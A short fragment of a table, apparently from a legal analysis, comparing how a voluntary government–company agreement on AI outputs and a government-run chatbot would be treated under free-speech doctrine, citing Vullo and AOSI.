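| Voluntary agreement | None if the company is free to refuse; *Vullo* if officials coerce it; *AOSI* if it becomes a contract term | The September 2026 accord | Lawful while voluntary; may harden into a purchasing requirement |
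| The government's own model | Government speech, subject to equal protection and the ban on establishing a religion | An openly official chatbot | Lawful, but people needn't use it |
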